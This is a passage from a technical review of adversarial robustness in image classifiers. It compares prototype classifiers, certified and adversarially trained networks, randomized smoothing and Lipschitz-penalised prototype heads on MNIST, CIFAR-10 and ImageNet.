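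The networks are ahead at larger ℓ∞ budgets. Voráček and Hein used their prototype classifiers with ℓ∞ distances for this test. At a budget of 0.3, their model has a robust accuracy of 79% and GLVQ about 81%, each known to within 0.3 points. CROWN-IBP, a network trained on bounds passed from layer to layer, has between 93.0% and 94.0%. At 0.4, the gap widens to at least 21 points. None of these intervals overlap, so the ranking is proven for these models.

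However, changing the distance alone made a large difference. In the 2019 comparison, GLVQ with Euclidean distances kept only 5% at ℓ∞ 0.3, compared with about 81% here. Choosing the distance does roughly the same for a prototype classifier as choosing the training perturbations does for a network, and a comparison that matches only the attacker's norm doesn't account for this choice.

One of the strongest certified networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, with a certified accuracy of 93.1%, is built from neurons that compute distances. Each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and a learned set of weights, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each neuron therefore resembles a prototype, and the network's lead of 12 points or more over the prototype classifiers more likely comes from stacking layers of distances than from avoiding distances.

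### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, prototype classifiers have lower clean and proven accuracy than certified neural networks. At the usual ℓ2 budget for these networks, 36/255 or about 0.14, Voráček and Hein report exact robust accuracies of 41.9% for their own prototype classifier, 41.5% for GLVQ and 29.7% for one-nearest-neighbour. The robust accuracy of the networks is between 58.4% and 69.2% for GloRob and between 60.7% and 70.4% for LocLip. Both lower bounds exceed the prototype classifier's clean accuracy of 49.2%, so larger margins alone could not close the gap.

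Two tables in the appendix that contains these results disagree. The first gives 43.9% for the prototypes at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 41.9% at 36/255 and 36.4% at 0.25, but the second gives 41.9% at 0.1. The values for GLVQ and one-nearest-neighbour are shifted in the same way. The column heading in the second table is probably wrong, because the values in the first fall as the budget grows, as they should, and Fazlyab and colleagues list the second table's GloRob and LocLip accuracies at 36/255.

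The column error makes the prototypes look slightly worse next to MMR-U, whose robust accuracy is between 46.4% and 48.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The prototypes' correct figure is 43.9%, which is still lower. For the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, robust accuracy is between 35.4% and 36.2% for MMR-U, 35.2% for GLVQ and 32.7% for Voráček and Hein's prototypes. The column error hardly matters there, because the ℓ∞ attack determines the prototypes' scores. MMR-U's lead over GLVQ is proven, but it could be as small as 20 images out of 10,000.

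MMR-U's clean accuracy is only 53.0%, so these close results compare prototypes with a network that lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for guarantees in several norms. Voráček and Hein acknowledge that prototypes on raw pixels are not competitive here and attribute this to the Euclidean distance.

### Randomized smoothing

The strongest ℓ2 guarantees come from Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot much change the share of copies that receive each label.

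Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a precise guarantee in 2019. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, then the label of the smoothed classifier is safe up to an ℓ2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, the safe distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

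Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. Each certificate then has a small chance of being wrong. With an error probability of 0.1% per image, about ten of 10,000 certificates could be false, which would change certified accuracy by only 0.1 points. Two other differences from a deterministic proof matter more. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, and certifying one image can take 100,000 passes through the network.

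Sampling also limits the distance that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993 (at an error probability of 0.1%), which limits the certificate to 3.8σ. For σ = 0.5 this is about 1.9, so no image can be certified at a budget of 2, however robust the smoothed classifier is.

A ceiling of this kind probably explains an odd result on MNIST. Voráček and Hein compare their prototypes with two smoothed networks:

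| MNIST, in per cent | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes, exact | 97.3 | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Smoothed network, σ = 0.5, certified | 98.7 | 81.8 | 0 |
| Smoothed network, σ = 1, certified | 93.7 | 62.7 | 44.9 |

At a budget of 1.5, the network with σ = 0.5 is more robust than the prototypes, apart from the small chance that its bound is wrong, because its lower bound exceeds their exact value. The robust accuracy of zero that Voráček and Hein point out for this network at 2.0 is only a lower bound, and a classifier that withstands perturbations of 1.5 on 82% of images is unlikely to fail on all of them at 2.0. The network with σ = 1 has weaker guarantees than the prototypes at both budgets, but its true robust accuracy could be higher than theirs. Without an attack on the smoothed networks, these figures don't show which classifier is more robust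 in these cases.

Smoothing works with any classifier, so an evaluator could also smooth the prototype model. Both models would then have the same kind of guarantee, but the prototype model would lose its exact distances and fast predictions.

### Certified networks since 2022

The networks in Voráček and Hein's tables date from 2018 to 2022, and certified networks have improved a lot since then. The best recent deterministic results on CIFAR-10 come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They avoid the loose product of Lipschitz constants by building the network almost entirely from operations that preserve lengths, mainly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector. Most networks use convolutions to combine information from neighbouring positions in the image, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if it just shifts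 the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore use plain shifts. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The table gives results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Hu and colleagues also report the figure for BRONet, an earlier network of the same kind.

| Classifier | Year | Clean accuracy | Proven robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
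| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 2022 | 49.2 | 41.9 |
| GloRob | 2021 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues' network | 2023 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt, larger and with generated training images | 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the prototypes trailed GloRob by 16.5 points in proven accuracy, and they now trail the best LipNeXt by about 40. Some of the recent gain comes from extra training images produced by a generative model, which Voráček and Hein did not use, but LipNeXt still leads by 31 points without them.

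Khan and colleagues repeat the 2022 claim that Voráček and Hein's classifier has the best certified ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST among deterministic methods, citing the original comparison. Fazlyab and colleagues' 2023 network doesn't overturn this claim, since its certified accuracy at a budget of 1.58 is 63.4%, almost ten points below the prototypes' 73.0%. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, but not on MNIST, so their results aren't directly comparable.

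The prototypes' lead may not hold, though. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by nine points from Fazlyab and colleagues' network to LipNeXt trained without generated images. An equal gain on MNIST would bring the networks to about 72%, nearly level with the prototypes. It is uncertain whether a 2026-type network would gain that much on MNIST, but training one at a perturbation budget of 1.58 would test this and take little compute by current standards.

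## What robustly trained neural networks achieve now

On CIFAR-10, the best certified network has a proven robust accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Networks without certificates now reach about 86% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5. Nearly all of these uncertified networks come from adversarial training, which has changed considerably since Madry and colleagues trained the MNIST network used in the 2019 comparison. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack unless another attack is named, so they are upper bounds on the true values.

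### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Madry and colleagues look for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where f_θ is the network and E the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task at a fixed budget. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attacker produces. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow the usual recipe, with a budget of 8/255. One training step works like this:

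1. Take a batch of images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent with a step size of 2/255.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and update θ to lower the loss.

The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. Step 3 holds the perturbation fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if step 2 finds the true maximum, but the attack's ten steps only approximate it. The attack makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

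Adversarial training rewards a margin of a specified size, measured in the attack's norm, as a linear classifier shows. With labels y = ±1, the score s = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers s by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the loss at s − ε‖w‖₁ rather than at s. That quantity is positive only if x is further than ε from the boundary in ℓ∞. Ordinary training has no such term, and GLVQ rewards only relative margins.

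### TRADES and the price of robustness

Robust error has two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong from the start, and images that it gets right but that some allowed perturbation flips. In the earlier example with 90% clean and 63% robust accuracy, the 37 errors split into 10 and 27. Zhang and colleagues built a training loss on this split in 2019 and called it TRADES:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

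The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the clean one, and is zero if they agree. The second term penalizes changes in the network's output anywhere within the budget, without using the label, and β sets its weight.

With little training data, raising β makes a network more robust but substantially lowers its clean accuracy. Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two weights on the second term of the TRADES loss. With a weight of 0.2, clean accuracy was 91.5%, but accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 was only 3.3%. With a weight of 2, the figures were 81.9% and 41.5%. Ordinary adversarial training did slightly better than the second version on both measures, at 84.1% and 43.1%, so TRADES makes the trade-off adjustable but does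 not always improve it.

The trade-off is much smaller with more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images as well as CIFAR-10. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.2%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3.

### Robust overfitting

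In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training, typically soon after the learning rate drops, and then declines, while its robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, continuing long after the network fits its training images perfectly usually doesn't harm its test accuracy.

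The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting some training images aside, attacking them after each epoch (one pass through the training set), and keeping the version of the network that did best on them. Rice and colleagues found that this alone matched most of the gains reported for newer training losses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists their network at 53.4%, compared with 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for Madry and colleagues' network, but Rice and colleagues' network has layers twice as wide as those of the other two.

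Other remedies smooth the solution. Weight averaging uses a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts both the network's inputs and its parameters in a direction that raises the loss. A network with the same architecture as Madry and colleagues' reached 56.2% using this method without extra data.

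More training images seem to remove most of the problem. Wu and colleagues tested the last version of each network, without early stopping, and their longest run, of 10,000 epochs, still gave their highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

### More images and larger networks

The next table shows results, in per cent, for the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255. A WideResNet is a residual network with widened layers. The first number in its name is the number of layers, and the second is the width multiplier.

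| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Madry and colleagues) | none | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5 | 64.2 |
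| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |

Five of these networks share one architecture, and their robust accuracy ranges from 57.1% to 70.7%. Most of that difference comes from the training data. The robust accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone has hardly improved since 2020, and the best such network on the leaderboard, from 2024, reaches 58.1%.

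The generated images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one whose images resemble real ones more closely. The usual measure of this resemblance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Their network scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 network of the same architecture, with half as many generated images.

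A generator can help even when it has learned from the same 50,000 images. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training has to fix the label in a whole region around each image, and a large network can do this for 50,000 images by memorising them. The generator's millions of new variants make memorising harder.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect in a single network, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters. (A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others.) They varied the share of generated images in training and tested with a 40-step gradient attack:

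| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Seventeen points separate the first row from the fourth, and the network that never saw a real CIFAR-10 image was almost the best.

Network size matters less. A 2021 WideResNet with 267 million parameters had 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 63.4% for one from the same year with 36 million parameters, when both trained on 100 million generated images. A 2023 redesign of the WideResNet added only 0.4 points with the same number of generated images. The effect of activation functions (the nonlinear step between layers) is harder to isolate. A 2021 network with a learned activation had 61.6% robust accuracy, 0.8 points more than another network of the same size, but it also trained on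 about six times as many generated images.

Wu and colleagues argue that transformers beat WideResNets. With equal training length and the same 50 million generated images, their 85-million-parameter transformer reached 71.3% robust accuracy, only slightly more than the 70.7% of a WideResNet three times its size. Their best result, 75.0%, came from a 302-million-parameter transformer trained five times as long. The same transformer reached 72.2% after the shorter training.

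### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. To the test losses they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first term disappears as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both, and it depends on the quality of the images: it equals E · (1 + FID)^c, with c another fitted constant. For one of their better generators, E′ is 0.56. For a perfect generator, it would be 0.48.

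The formula was useful at realistic scales. As compute increases, the best model size N and amount of data D grow at about the same rate, which meant that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same compute, a WideResNet with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the record holder, which had 267 million. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more compute and reached 73.7%.

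Their long-range forecast, converted from loss to accuracy, flattens out near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs, even with unlimited data. Their record network took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the curve to almost a billion times as much computation. It also assumes no improvement in the architecture or the training method.

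To see whether the 90% figure reflects a flaw in the networks or in the test, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that the record network got wrong. The three people labelled about 64% of these correctly on average. If they had labelled all the other perturbed images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

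The corrected score is slightly too high. The team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so the correction could only raise its score. The match between the human score of 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, because the images came from an attack on one network and three colleagues are a very small sample.

The finding still matters for choosing a budget, because a budget can be too large even when it is far below half the distance between real images with different labels. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest such ℓ∞ distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.27, so these pairs would allow perfect robust accuracy up to a budget of 0.135. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at less than a quarter of that budget.

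### The leading scores and how well they hold up

The table gives the highest scores in per cent, with parameters in millions. The last column shows the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists after accounting for stronger attacks, and a dash marks figures that come from AutoAttack alone.

| Test | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
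| | The same with MeanSparse | about 365 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 302 | 95.8 | 75.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 95.5 | 85.0 | – |
| | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 267 | 95.5 | 87.3 | – |
| | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 302 | 97.0 | 86.1 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| | The same with MeanSparse | 267 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
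| | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 302 | 82.5 | 44.1 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | about 197 | 78.8 | 62.1 | – |

The MeanSparse figures for ℓ2 and ImageNet come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on all four tests, but this no longer holds on two of them.

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network. The operation replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so small changes to them vanish. It also flattens the gradient there, which is a typical source of gradient masking. Under the paper's adaptive attack on a ResNet-18, the operation still appeared to add 2.0 to 3.7 points.

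RobustBench lists lower figures for MeanSparse networks under a gradient attack that replaces the flat step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points to the CIFAR-10 record holder, 1.0 to another CIFAR-10 network and 2.1 to the CIFAR-100 leader. Under the stronger gradient attack, the three networks scored 0.6, 2.1 and 0.4 points lower with MeanSparse than without it. If the ImageNet and ℓ2 figures dropped as much as these did, the ImageNet figure would be between 59% and 60%, and the ℓ2 figure would be below that of Wu and colleagues' transformer.

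Some corrections are larger. A 2021 defence based on differential equations had a robust accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples crafted on the network it builds on reduced this to 64.2%.

The transformer results need a different caution, because Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves and their networks don't appear on the leaderboard. Nothing about a plain vision transformer suggests masked gradients, so the figures are probably about right, but the lead over the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 is only 1.3 points. (One of their tables gives 74.94% where the text gives 74.97%.) In June 2026, Wang still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a good record of the field up to 2024 but a weaker guide to later work.

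ImageNet has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is half as large, at 4/255. Transformers have the highest robust accuracy on it. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.6% robust accuracy for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, after ten epochs of training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites another Swin-B, from a public software library, with 47.4%. The two networks have the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies differ by almost nine points, so architecture alone is a poor guide to robustness without the training recipe.

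### What robustness costs

The 10²¹ operations used to train the record CIFAR-10 network would take a single GPU about a month at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume, and longer in practice. Going by their reported speed, Wu and colleagues trained their largest transformer in about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Neither figure includes the time needed to generate the images. Someone who only needs a baseline can avoid this training, because RobustBench offers many of its networks for download.

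Adversarial training takes less compute with one attack step instead of ten, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack and loses all robustness to attacks with more steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests both approaches on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network at four increasing perturbation budgets. Ten-step training gave robust accuracies of 23.8%, 15.6%, 10.9% and 4.1%. A one-step method stayed within about a point of these at the first three budgets but dropped to zero at the fourth, where a variant with an added penalty kept 3.5%. One-step training is therefore good enough for a baseline at moderate budgets.

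The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. Hou and Liu's experiments isolate it well, since only the perturbation budget in training changes. Training ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255 rather than none lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10, 19.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Bunzel compared 186 published robust networks with undefended ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

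| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust networks, compared with an undefended network of the same architecture | −7.9 | −4.0 | −14.0 | −8.5 |
| Ten most robust networks, compared with the best undefended network | −5.9 | −5.7 | −21.2 | −13.1 |

The first row covers only networks whose exact architecture has a published undefended result. It probably understates how much accuracy recent networks lose to robust training, because many of them trained on millions of generated images and their undefended counterparts didn't. The second row probably overstates the loss, because the most accurate undefended networks often learn from huge external photo collections. In both rows, the loss is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

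### Protection outside the trained norm

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. In Scionis and colleagues' evaluation, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 4.4% in ℓ1, so it has at most 4.4% if the attacker may choose the norm. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 has at most 43.6% under the same condition. If a comparison covers several norms but includes only one network trained in a single norm, its result could depend on which of these two it includes.

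Multi-norm training aims for robustness in all the norms at once. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions. One attacks each training image in every norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, and the other trains on the average loss over the norms. Both need several attacks per training step, which multiplies the computation again.

Some of that work may be unnecessary. For a linear classifier with weights w, the distances from an image to the boundary in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are s/‖w‖∞, s/‖w‖₂ and s/‖w‖₁, with s as before. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, it follows that

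(ℓ2 distance)² ≥ (ℓ1 distance) × (ℓ∞ distance)

A linear classifier that withstands ℓ1 perturbations of size 12 and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255 thus also withstands ℓ2 perturbations of size √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is more than the usual 0.5. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which are not linear, but it suggests that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are the norms to train on.

Training a network for more norms usually lowers its robust accuracy in each. The network trained in three norms that Scionis and colleagues tested had 58.9% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, compared with 77.1% for the ResNet-18 trained only in ℓ2, although the two may differ in more than their training norms. Hou and Liu attribute such drops in accuracy to a conflict between the objectives.

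### Choosing a baseline

An undefended network is a poor baseline for a prototype classifier. RobustBench lists one with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, so any classifier that gets a few images right under attack would beat it. The 2017 MNIST network of Madry and colleagues is also no longer a good baseline, even at the norm and budget it was trained for. At ℓ∞ 0.3, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 88.5%, while CROWN-IBP has a proven robust accuracy of 93.0%. The Madry network was never a fair test of adversarial training in ℓ2 or ℓ0, because it was trained only for ℓ∞.

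A suitable baseline is a network that was trained against attacks in the same norm as the comparison, at or near the test budget, and has remained robust under attacks tailored to its design. RobustBench lists several for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the choice among them depends on how much data and how large a network the comparison allows. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

| Training images | 18-layer network | Large WideResNet |
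|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.7% / 52.5% | 86.1% / 58.1% |
| With generated images | 87.4% / 58.5% | 93.7% / 73.7% |

With 100 million generated images, the 18-layer network slightly outperforms the best large network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A prototype classifier that learns from 50,000 images should be compared with the first row, and one that uses generated images, or an embedding trained on them, should be compared with the second. Voráček and Hein's prototypes on raw pixels have a clean accuracy of 49.2%, lower than every robust accuracy in this table, so prototypes need a network's embedding to compete on CIFAR-10.

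## Prototypes on top of a neural network

Prototype classifiers for photographs usually apply the nearest prototype rule to a network's embedding φ(x) of the image x rather than to its pixels. Training brings the embeddings of two dog photographs close together even if their pixels differ greatly, which solves much of the accuracy problem. On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues reached 79% clean accuracy with a small network and one GLVQ prototype per class, while a GLVQ model on raw pixels reached 48.6% with 128 prototypes per class.

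### Why the pixel guarantee no longer holds

The hypothesis margin still exists after this change, but it now gives a distance that the embedding, rather than the image, can move without changing the label. Suppose φ(x) is at distance 1 from the nearest right-class prototype and 3 from the nearest wrong-class one. The margin is 1, so the label cannot change while the embedding moves by less than 1. But the attacker changes pixels, and the margin doesn't show how far the embedding moves in response. If a pixel change of ℓ2 length 0.01 can move the embedding by 2, that tiny change may be enough to change the label. The image is probably very safe if no change of that length can move the embedding by more than 0.001. Matrix LVQ was weak for the same reason, with a linear map in place of the network.

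A short theorem supplies the missing piece. It first appeared in a 2026 conference paper by Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, and Khan and colleagues build their longer study on it. Let f be the classifier that works on embeddings, and suppose two conditions hold at an image x:

1. The network is L-Lipschitz around x, so ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every image y.
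2. The classifier f gives the same label to every embedding within ε of φ(x).

Then the whole model gives the same label to every image within ε/L of x. To prove it, take any image y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L. By the first condition, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ε/L = ε. By the second, f(φ(y)) = f(φ(x)).

In the example above, ε can be any value below 1, so the guarantee covers pixel changes up to a length of about 0.005 when L = 200 and about 10 when L = 0.1. The proof uses the first condition only for images within ε/L of x, so the network may stretch distances elsewhere by any amount.

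The theorem does not require prototypes. Khan and colleagues write that a linear layer with softmax has no margin of its own, but any point off a linear classifier's boundary has a positive distance to that boundary, given by a simple formula. Ordinary training may make that distance small, but the theorem still applies.

### Why a smaller L need not help

Training the network to have a smaller L does not by itself increase the guaranteed radius, ε/L, because the margins can shrink too. For example, dividing all embeddings and prototypes by ten reduces L and every margin to a tenth of their old values, so ε/L stays the same. Every image keeps its label, so the model is exactly as robust as before. At the extreme, a network that sends every image to the same point has L = 0 and cannot tell any classes apart.

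Training makes a model more robust only if it reduces the stretching of small perturbations by more than it reduces the distances between classes. Limiting L alone does not ensure this. A linear layer trained together with the network can offset a uniform shrinkage by enlarging its weights.

### A penalty on stretching

Khan and colleagues try to keep L small with a penalty. For each training image x, they create a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and they add this term to the cross-entropy:

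λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²)

The term is zero if the network stretches the distance between x and y by a factor of at most L. Computing it takes only one extra forward pass per batch, far less computation than the repeated gradient steps of adversarial training. The experiments use L = 0.032 and a weight of λ = 10, with σ = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, here at 64 × 64 pixels.

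The penalty discourages stretching but doesn't rule it out. The table shows how often sampled pairs exceeded the limit of 0.032 and the average factor by which the network stretched them.

| Dataset | Weight λ | Pairs over the limit | Mean stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
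| | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the chosen weight of 10, the condition fails on a quarter of the pairs on MNIST and on nearly all of them on CIFAR-10. Enforcing it more strictly lowers accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they report as empirical, not certified.

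The mean stretch also understates what an attacker can do, because the noise points in random directions and the attacker chooses the worst one. If the MNIST embedding were linear, its 16 outputs would depend on at most 16 independent directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Random noise spreads evenly over all 784 dimensions, so only 16/784, or 1/49, of its squared length falls in those directions. The largest stretch would therefore be at least seven times the typical one. With a mean of 0.028, the true L would be at least 0.2, about six times the target. For CIFAR-10, with 64 outputs and 3,072 inputs, the factor is also about seven, so L would be at least 0.56. These are rough estimates because the real networks are not linear, but they suggest that dividing a margin by 0.032 would greatly overstate the guaranteed radius.

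### Three heads on two embeddings

The main experiment combines each of two embedding networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, with each of three final classifiers, or heads. The linear head is the softmax layer that was trained with the network. The second head is a linear support vector machine (SVM). The GLVQ head has one prototype per class. Each prototype starts as a random training image and remains an image throughout, and the network embeds it whenever the model computes a distance.

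Khan and colleagues freeze each embedding network before fitting the SVM and the prototypes. They train for 50 epochs and test on held-out fifths of the training set. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and the other two networks have three. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and, for MNIST, the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack needed.

| Embedding | Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | C&W distance, MNIST |
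|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 0.91 |
| | SVM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 0.91 |
| | GLVQ | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 1.57 |
| With penalty | Linear | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 | 1.79 |
| | SVM | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 1.79 |
| | GLVQ | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 2.93 |

They also ran FGSM and PGD in ℓ∞, at budgets up to 0.4 on MNIST and 17/255 on the other two datasets. PGD took 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the others.

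The MNIST results are the clearest. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty (Lipschitz-GLVQ) keeps about 53% accuracy under PGD, while all three models without the penalty drop to nearly zero. Under FGSM, Lipschitz-GLVQ keeps 81% at the same budget and 43% at 0.40. Its accuracy at 0.20 is 28 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would greatly overstate its robustness.

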